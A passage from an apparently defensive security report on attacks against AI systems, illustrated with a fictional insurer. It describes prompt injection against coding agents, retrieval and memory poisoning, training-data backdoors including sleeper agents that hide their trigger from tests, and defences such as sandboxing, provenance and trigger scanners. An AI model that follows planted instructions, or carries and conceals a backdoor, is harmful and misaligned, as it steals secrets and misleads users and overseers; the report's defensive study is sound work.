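| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

Running a project's tests executes the code in them, so a poisoned test is especially dangerous. An agent fixing a bug, by contrast, reads and edits selected files and may never run the poisoned one. In further experiments with GPT-5.5, and with two other agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, running tests was again the riskiest task. Codex had the highest attack success rates overall.

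The experiment measured how often the agent ran harmful code in the planted files, so it did not directly measure prompt injection. A careful agent might have inspected the code first, but a programmer who ran the same tests by hand could also have triggered the attack.

Some runs included security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. With these rules, Codex warned users more often, but the attack success rate did not clearly fall. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came too late. Very brief, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29%, but the reason is unclear. The researchers suggest in one place that the agent did less work, and in another that it explored more and found the planted files.

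*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) measured more directly how often coding assistants follow planted instructions. The researchers put poisoned rule files into five codebases, gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary programming tasks, and recorded the commands the assistants ran. Across 314 malicious instructions, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Agents are meant to follow rule files, so the same agents might be less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's bug report. The tests also used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

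Chu, citing Maloyan and colleagues, gives a similar range of 50% to 80% for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Chu's summary omits the number of tests and the product versions, so it is a weak basis for comparing those agents with current ones.

Attacks on real projects appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and confirmed 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request. More than half targeted a specific agent that the project itself ran. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use, so some may have been researchers testing for flaws.

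When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. This suggests many real attempts are weaker than those in laboratory studies. But the search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed an attack like the one on Cline, which put the instruction in an issue's visible title.

### Defences for code agents

**Isolated environments.** A company can run the agent on a temporary machine that contains only the files needed for the task. A deceived agent then can't delete the programmer's own files or search them for passwords. Isolation works poorly if the agent can still reach something valuable. The runs by Zhu and colleagues took place inside containers, a common form of isolation, but the containers also held the secret. Cline's temporary environment shared a cache with the release job. On a programmer's laptop, services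 that accept connections only from the same machine may treat those requests as safe. Microsoft warns that this is unsafe when an agent can both browse the web and contact those services.

The agent's work also has to leave the environment eventually. If the agent has added a hidden flaw to the claims website, isolation will not stop a programmer from accepting the change.

**Short-lived and narrow credentials.** Wexcombe could give its agent a token that opens one repository and expires after an hour. An attacker who stole it could still use it to do harm, but only in that repository and only until it expired. Nx and Cline stopped using long-lived tokens to publish on npm, which now checks that a release comes from an approved build job. This prevents a repeat of the direct token theft but offers less protection if an attacker controls the build job, because the release would appear genuine.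 Nx therefore also requires a person to approve each release with a second form of identification.

Records of where a release came from help only if someone checks them. The malicious Nx packages lacked the usual signed record, which helped the team recognise that the packages had not come through its build system. But Strumpflohner notes that npm still let people install them.

**Pinned and reviewed extensions.** Pinning an extension fixes its exact version so that it does not update automatically. A programmer who had pinned an earlier version of the Amazon Q extension would have avoided 1.84.0, but pinning also delays security fixes. Pinning gives less protection with a remote tool server, because the operator can change what the server does without the customer installing anything. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* warns that a tool's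 name and summary may stay the same while the text that guides the model changes. It advises companies to list their approved servers and review changes to them.

A listing in a public registry is not evidence that anyone has reviewed a server. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports that nine of 11 registries accepted a malicious test submission without review.

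**Separate handling of outside contributions.** An agent that reads issues filed by outsiders rarely needs a command line or publishing credentials. Wexcombe could have one agent sort outside reports into a fixed list of categories, and pass a report to an agent with more access only after a programmer has read it. Nx now requires approval before its build system runs for any outside contributor. These measures would not catch a malicious dependency or an insider whose contributions skip the check.

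Removing HTML comments before the agent reads an issue is an easy extra measure. In the replay by Nakibly and Babo, it stopped every attack that had worked. It would not have helped Cline, and it can disrupt projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. Some of those comments record an approval or a skipped check, and anyone who can post a comment could imitate them. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real markers, but they found attempts to forge verdicts. An agent with no command line can still cause harm if other software relies on the category it chooses. A report wrongly marked as safe could go straight to Wexcombe's more powerful agent, unless a programmer checks the report itself.

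## Poisoning of document stores and agent memory

Every customer and call-centre worker relies on the answers from Wexcombe's policy search. Someone who plants one convincing document in its store could mislead thousands of people, even though the search has no command line and can't open anyone's claim. This attack is known as retrieval poisoning. Agents that keep notes between sessions have a similar weakness, because one planted note can affect their work weeks later.

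### Three documents about refunds

A customer asks whether Wexcombe refunds the excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays. It does not, but three documents in the store could make the search answer "yes":

| Document | What it contains | Retrieval poisoning? | Indirect prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repair firm's handbook | A false statement that Wexcombe refunds the excess to customers who choose this firm | Yes | Not in the usual sense, because it contains no instruction |
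| Another firm's price list | A hidden instruction to the model to promise a refund | Yes | Yes |
| An old Wexcombe leaflet | An accurate description of a refund offer that has since ended | No, because nobody planted it to mislead | No |

The leaflet misleads customers as badly as the handbook does, but the remedy is routine maintenance of the document store. If the product team deleted the leaflet and a dishonest employee put it back, that would be retrieval poisoning, even though the text had not changed. Investigators therefore sometimes need to know who added a document as well as what it contains.

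None of the three documents changes the model, so *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) concludes that defences must work at the retrieval stage. Cleanup is also easier than after training-data poisoning, where deleting the poisoned file does not change a model that has already learned from it. Once Wexcombe finds the false handbook, it can delete the file and its chunks, and the next answer will no longer draw on them.

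### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a planted document works only if the search retrieves it for the attacker's target question and it then leads the LLM to give the attacker's answer.

The researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three standard sets and planted five false texts per question in document stores that held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million other texts. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not read the store, query the LLM or examine the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 as the LLM, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

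Other attacks in the same study met only one of the conditions. On Natural Questions, texts designed only to be retrieved reached the context almost every time, but they produced the attacker's answer for no more than 3% of questions. Texts optimised only to change the model's output never reached the context and had a 2% success rate.

Five poisoned texts are a tiny share of a store of millions, but the system retrieved only five passages for each question, and on Natural Questions about 96% of those were planted. The LLM usually had no genuine passage to compare with the false ones, so these figures are weak evidence of what happens when the context contains both.

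### Tests on more realistic stores

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and obtained a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. The planted texts reached the context as often as before, so the drop must have come from the model's answers or the scoring. When they added more documents containing the correct answers, the success rate fell to 11%.

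Another attack held up much better in the enlarged store. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text per question, and one version of it still succeeded 50% of the time. *Phantom* (2024) showed that a planted document can stay inactive until a question contains a chosen trigger word. It reported success rates of 93% for two such words on Natural Questions, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0% when they tested the attack.

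Working systems also split documents into chunks, which can cut a planted text in two, and many rerank the results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks became much less effective under these conditions, and *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that reranking alone caused a large drop in effectiveness. Customers also phrase questions in ways an attacker may not expect. In tests reported in *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), rewording the questions reduced the success of older attacks by a further 40–50%.

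All three papers then presented stronger attacks. The attack by Hu and colleagues planted one text per question in a system that split documents into short chunks, and it succeeded 88% of the time on questions about Harry Potter. Adding a reranker reduced the success rate only to 78%.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that combined keyword and vector search. The combination cut one attack's success rate from 38% to 0% in 50 trials, but an adapted attack then succeeded 20–44% of the time. The paper also includes a small study of 156,000 documents from a network security company, which is closer to Wexcombe's situation than Wikipedia is. Planted texts written for a different collection failed completely, but texts adapted to the company's own collection always ranked first or second in the search results. This measured only whether the search found them.

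The 97% figure from 2024 is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a current system. The weakness remains, however, because attackers who adapt to a realistic system can regain much of the effectiveness that the older attacks lost. These studies also assume that the attacker can get text into the store. At many companies this would be the hardest part of the attack, but Wexcombe lets its repair firms upload documents directly.

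### Controlling what enters the store

**Write access.** Wexcombe could stop direct uploads and have its product team approve each handbook. An outsider would then have to steal an employee's account, deceive a reviewer or find an accomplice. But review takes time, and a reviewer may miss one false sentence in a long handbook. Many stores also copy files automatically from websites and shared folders, so anyone who can edit those sources can change what the store contains.

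**Provenance records** show who supplied a document, when, and by what route. The upload software has to create them, because an attacker can put any author or date in the document. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) therefore assumes that an attacker controls every field a document declares about itself. With reliable records, Wexcombe could give its own policy wording priority over a supplier's handbook. After an attack, it could also find everything else from the same supplier.

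Kumar and Sahaym leave one case out of scope, a fluent falsehood from a legitimate source. The refund handbook is an example, since it came from an approved firm. Wexcombe could guard against this by limiting what each source is used for. Repair firms know how to dry out a kitchen, so the search could use their handbooks for that, but use only the product team's documents for questions about refunds. The software would have to identify the topic of each question, and customers often ask about both at once.

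**Access rights checked at retrieval.** The software can exclude documents that the user has no permission to open, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. But customers are allowed to read the handbook, so the check does not exclude it. Narrow permissions still limit the damage. If only the staff who manage repair firms could open newly uploaded handbooks, a false one could not mislead customers until someone released it more widely.

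### Filtering what the search returns

Published evaluations often overstate how well filters work. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations of defences against retrieval poisoning. In at least eight, the planted texts contained the target question word for word, as they do in the PoisonedRAG software. Legitimate documents rarely repeat a customer's exact question, so a filter can score well just by detecting the repetition. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the planted texts, the search still found 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

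Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the filter as its developers would deploy it. This is a serious omission. One defence that Kumar and Sahaym tested compares the retrieved documents and removes some that contradict each other. It wrongly rejected 42% of the clean documents. A contradiction is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which document is false. If Wexcombe's policy wording conflicts with an old leaflet, the software needs other information to choose the policy.

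The number of planted passages also affects detection. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector on systems that retrieved five passages. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one passage was planted and none when all five were. They also tried instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, this instruction raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

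Their results also depended on how they counted a successful attack, because searching answers for the attacker's words can make a good defence look useless. On HotpotQA, those words turned up in 60 of 100 answers with or without a defence called TrustRAG, but some of those answers mentioned the false claim in order to reject it. When an LLM judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, TrustRAG had reduced the number that did from 35 to 11.

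### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that limits the influence of any one passage. The LLM answers the question several times, using a different passage or small group of passages each time, and the software then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer generated from it.

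The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose Wexcombe's search retrieves ten passages for a question about refunds of the excess, and two of them are planted. The two planted passages produce the answer "yes". The other eight are genuine, but some may come from the old leaflet and others may not mention refunds. The vote excludes passages that do not address the question.

| Honest "no" | Honest but outdated "yes" | Honest, no answer | Final vote, no to yes | Result |
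|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 to 2 | Correct |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 to 2 | Correct |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 to 2 | Tie |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 to 4 | Tie |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 to 2 | Wrong |

Let $v_1$ be the number of honest votes for the leading answer, $v_2$ the number for the runner-up and $k'$ the number of planted passages. Whatever the attacker writes, the leading answer is safe if

$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

In the fourth row, the right answer has twice as many honest votes as the wrong one, but its lead of two is not enough. The outdated leaflet already supports the wrong answer, so the attacker has fewer votes to add.

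Only passages that contain the answer count, so eight genuine passages may not outnumber two planted ones. This is a problem for company documents, because Wexcombe may state its rule on refunds in a single clause. With the overlapping chunks described earlier, that clause might appear in two passages, and so might the false sentence in the handbook. One genuine document and one poisoned one would then tie. Putting the rule in more documents would help, as it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but every extra copy would have to be updated when the rule changes.

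Real answers are rarely a plain "yes" or "no". A vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords instead:

1. The LLM answers from each passage, or says that it doesn't know.
2. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword only once per answer, so that repetition gains the attacker nothing.
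3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The LLM writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

A second version adds up the probabilities that the LLM assigns to each possible next token when it works from different passages. This suits longer answers, which lose too much when reduced to keywords.

Xiang and colleagues mainly studied cases with one malicious passage among ten. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, against 69% for ordinary RAG. They could prove that it would answer 38% of the questions correctly whatever the malicious passage contained, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. Ordinary RAG had no such guarantee for any question. Against the attacks they ran, RobustRAG reduced success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

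Dahal and Xiong obtained weaker results with a version they adapted from the keyword method. On Natural Questions, with one planted passage among five, it reduced the number of answers endorsing the false claim from 42 to 20 out of 100. With five planted passages, 57% of answers endorsed the false claim. RobustRAG was not designed for that case, and Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably if the malicious passages outnumbered the useful ones.

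The design also needs several model calls per question, and it works poorly when an answer combines facts from different documents. Grouping passages helps with such questions, but one planted passage can then corrupt its whole group's answer.

### Agent memory

In memory poisoning, an outsider plants false facts or unauthorised instructions in the memory that an assistant keeps between conversations, as the CoSnitch flaw allowed. The outsider does not need upload permission, because the assistant writes the entries itself and may base them on whatever it has just read.

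Companies have already tried poisoning assistants' memory as a form of marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in emailed links to AI assistants. The companies had put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools made the buttons easy to add.

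Microsoft counted attempts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. It does not report how many people received biased recommendations. Even so, its count is better evidence of use outside the laboratory than anything known about the thefts from Copilot described earlier. A Wexcombe handler who clicked such a button on a repair firm's website might ask the copilot months later to recommend a firm, and would have no reason to connect the recommendation with the click.

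*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more damaging example, in which an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to another address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the statement as a preference might leak every later one as well. The paper also cites an October 2025 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, as evidence that this risk exists in practice.

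To measure the risk, the researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result in an agent's first session and then let it carry on with ordinary tasks. They ran 93 sequences of tasks with each of five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent followed it | Runs with at least one later success |
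|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

The two conditions from PoisonedRAG also apply here, but the system must first save the text. The memory systems differed most at the retrieval stage. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only related facts that left the instruction out. The attack worked more often when an automated process tuned the instruction to each system, later succeeding in 30% to 71% of runs.

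Poisoning works less often when the agent's memory already holds ordinary material. In longer tests that began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory, the agent followed the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But an agent does many tasks, and the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora.

Microsoft suggests that users check their saved memories and that security teams search for links that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Deleting the first bad entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it can copy the instruction into a new note about what it did. In A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one such copy. Recording which session and outside text produced each entry would make the copies easier to find.

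*MemPoison* (2026) found that checking entries before the system saves them worked much less well on anything subtler than a plainly corrupted entry. Some entries look harmless alone and do damage only when the agent retrieves them together or when a particular situation arises later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Wexcombe could require a handler's approval before the copilot saves anything based on outside text, but a handler might well approve a note that a certain repair firm is reliable.

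## Poisoning of training data and downloaded models

Poisoning a model usually takes more access than poisoning a document store, but the damage is harder to undo because the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. In October 2025, researchers found that 250 poisoned training documents could plant a simple hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes, but they did not show that so few documents could make a leading commercial model do anything dangerous.

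### Kinds of poisoning

Whether an attacker tampers with the training data (data poisoning) or directly with the model's parameters (model poisoning), the effect can be of three kinds:

| Kind | Effect | Example with Wexcombe's fraud classifier | Do ordinary tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | The model gets worse at everything | Scores become so unreliable that investigators ignore them | Usually, because accuracy falls |
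| Targeted poisoning | The model gives wrong outputs for a few chosen inputs | Claims involving one repair firm get low scores | Only if the tests include such claims |
| Backdoor poisoning | The model gives the attacker's output whenever a trigger appears | Any claim containing a certain phrase gets a low score | Only if the tests happen to include the trigger |

Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Availability poisoning is easier to notice, but a developer would rather find it before paying for training.

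Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted training text affects an LLM's general quality. They used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. If ε is the corrupted share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *C* and *a* depend on the model and the stage of training. Under standard smooth assumptions, *a* would be 2, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. In one version of the researchers' simplified mathematical model, *a* can be as low as 0.5, and the same cut would then reduce the damage only to about a third. These experiments used larger shares of bad text than backdoor studies do, because the aim was to lower quality across the board.

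### Where a company is exposed

**The base model's web data.** Wexcombe did not choose the web pages that its LLM's developer collected, and it can't inspect them. Anyone who publishes text online has some chance of getting it into the next model's training data.

Suppose Wexcombe fine-tunes a model on old support tickets to draft replies in the company's style. Customers wrote much of that text, and a hostile customer could have written some of it to influence the model. The fraud classifier has the same weakness because it learns from claims that claimants and repair firms submitted.

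**Downloaded models.** Someone who offers a model on a public repository may have controlled its entire training, including the answers it was taught to treat as correct. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes two dangers. The model's file may contain ordinary malware, which runs when a programmer loads it, or the weights may contain a backdoor, which involves no malicious code. Fine-tuning a backdoored model on Wexcombe's clean data may not remove the backdoor.

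### Attacks outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they describe three targets. In 2016, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline after users poisoned it through conversation in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let malicious mail through. The third target was VirusTotal, the threat intelligence service mentioned earlier.

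All three services kept updating their models with material from the public. Wexcombe's fraud classifier resembles them if the company retrains it on each year's claims. None of these cases involved pre-training an LLM, and the studies that follow are all experiments or simulations.

### The 250-document study

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly ran the October 2025 study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, randomly mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as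 the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, where an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

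The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total:

| Model | Training data | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%, or one token in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%, or one token in 619,000 |

The number of poisoned documents an attack needed hardly changed with model size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, in which case an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 on the largest. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models see more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn, which may explain the result.

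The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Wexcombe therefore shouldn't expect thousands of legitimate support tickets to dilute a few dozen malicious ones. But the researchers wrote both the requests and the answers in their poisoned examples, whereas a customer writes only the ticket and Wexcombe's staff write the reply. A hostile customer would probably find the attack harder, unless an accomplice on the staff supplied the replies.

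The 250-document result may not apply to every model. The study tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers put the documents straight into the training data. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or bypass safety guardrails.

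*Gaperon* (2025) reports a backdoor in a larger model, with 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless triggers that made the model switch language about 99% of the time. However, they used 25,600 examples for each trigger, so the result doesn't show whether 250 would have been enough.

### Getting documents into the training data

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. Publishers often distribute such a dataset as a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents later. If a listed domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and change what developers download from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

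Carlini and colleagues studied known sources, such as listed domains and Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could use comments on ordinary websites, and estimated the chance of success at each stage:

1. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section.
2. When software extracted the text of those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.
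3. Of the pages that still contained a planted comment, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these gives

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. They simulated the comments and posted nothing on live sites. Real websites may block automated posts, so the estimate could be too high. It also depends on one openly published set of filters, and the leading AI companies may use stricter ones. Adverts turned out to be a dead end for the attacker, because their text does not reach the training data.

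### Whether poisoning survives later training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models with harmful behaviours that stayed dormant until a trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training with human feedback and even adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. However, the researchers inserted the backdoors after pre-training and had full control of the models, so their results apply more to a dishonest model supplier than to a stranger who posts text on the web.

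Two studies from 2026 tracked the effects of poisoned data from pre-training to the finished model, and their findings differ on the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, it raised the preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in models of both 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Training on clean instructions then reduced the effect to 7.4 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger.

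Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that larger models kept more of the poison. They trained small command-line agents, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, and then put each agent through three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program. For each test prompt, the researchers let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if it produced the command at least once:

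| Parameters | Trigger: ordinary text in the user's own request | Trigger: a rare string planted in what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The scoring overstates the attack's success if the attacker gets only one attempt. An agent with an independent 2% chance of producing the command on each attempt would do so at least once in 32 attempts about 48% of the time. However, an attacker who targets a widely used agent gets many attempts. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger, so routine testing would have missed the backdoor.

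Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting the false association it learned earlier. This might also explain why their results disagree with those of Graf and colleagues, because practice in answering ordinary questions could weaken a mild preference between companies without affecting a rule about a trigger. The models in both studies are far smaller than current commercial ones, so the trend could change in larger models.

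In a single run with the rare string, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more text than Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The backdoor remained, but the agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts. This is evidence against assuming that 250 documents would be enough for a more dangerous behaviour.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

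A backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and the scanner gets the model to reveal fragments of this text. It then tests suspicious phrases from the fragments. When a phrase is a trigger, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less random. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

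Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and had a low false-positive rate. It acknowledges that the method is weaker when the backdoor produces varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so Wexcombe could scan a model it has downloaded but not one it rents.

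Other methods look inside the model in different ways:

- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports finding text close to the trigger in a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent. None of this text set off the hidden behaviour, so an investigator would have had a strong clue but no proof.
- Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the situation that causes it. Their tools worked on simple artificial backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.
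- *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that detected triggers almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some of those features did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily have removed the backdoor.
- *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A scanner that assumes a fixed output, for example, may miss a backdoor that produces a different kind of output. A developer can retrain or prune a suspect model, but it is hard to check that the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger.

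### What each defence can catch

| Defence | Poisoned web pages | Hostile support tickets | Backdoored weights | Malware in a model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | Only if the content changed after publication | No | Only if someone replaced the published file | Only if someone replaced the published file |
| Provenance records | Help to exclude or trace risky sources | Help to trace the writer | Show who supplied the model | Show who supplied the file |
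| Data filtering | Some | Some | No | No |
| Scanning of model files | No | No | No | Often |
| Search for triggers | Some resulting backdoors, if the weights are available | Some resulting backdoors, if the weights are available | Some | No |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. If a dataset's publisher lists the hash of every item, a developer can reject any item that no longer matches. This stops attackers who buy lapsed domains after the dataset is published and replace the content hosted there. But a matching hash shows only that the content has not changed since the publisher recorded it, so it does not help if the content was already poisoned or if the publisher is the attacker.

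**Provenance.** A developer can prefer trusted sources and give less weight to pages where strangers can post. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text and comparing copies of a page over time. Wexcombe could record who wrote each ticket and reply in its fine-tuning data. After an attack, it could trace the bad examples to an account and retrain without any of that account's data.

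**Filtering.** Web filters remove a lot of text, but they were not designed to detect poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments got through, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones. Some developers also have an LLM rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. An attacker can also offset filtering by planting more documents, since a filter that caught 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would still leave 250.

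A company has more options with a small classifier. It can drop any example that lowers accuracy when added, which works best against availability poisoning. It can also split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned claim then affects only one model and can move at most one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for those answers without poisoning, $k$ poisoned claims cannot change the result as long as

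$$v_1-v_2>2k$$

With 50 models and a vote of 40 to 10, Wexcombe's decision would be safe against 14 poisoned claims. The company could afford to train 50 fraud classifiers, although each would learn from fewer claims and might be less accurate. Pre-training 50 LLMs would cost far too much.

**Scanning of model files.** Malware scanners look for malicious code, so they can stop a model file that would run such code when loaded. A backdoor in the weights is a pattern of numbers, so a clean malware scan is no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

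**Treating the model as untrusted.** Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker may control a model's output and to limit the harm it could do. This is the most useful advice for a company that rents its LLM, because the company can follow it without access to the weights or the training data. If Wexcombe's code agent had the backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied, a sandbox without internet access would stop it from downloading the attacker's program, whatever triggered the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) also proposes defences that inspect an agent's tool calls.

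Such controls work less well when the harmful output, such as a subtle flaw in new code or a low fraud score, looks like normal work. Wexcombe could check its fraud classifier by sending a random 3% of low-scoring claims to an investigator. If an attacker submitted 50 false claims with a trigger, the chance that at least one would reach an investigator would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

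## Evasion of classifiers and filters

A fraudster who can't tamper with the training of Wexcombe's fraud classifier can still adjust a claim until it gets a low fraud score. Attackers also use this technique, called evasion, against spam filters, malware scanners and identity checks. Some defences have mathematical guarantees, but these are much better suited to images than to emails, programs or insurance claims.

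### A small change and a wrong label

Suppose a classifier *f* correctly gives an input *x* the label *y*. In evasion, the attacker finds a change *d* such that

$$f(x+d)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|d\|\le\varepsilon$$

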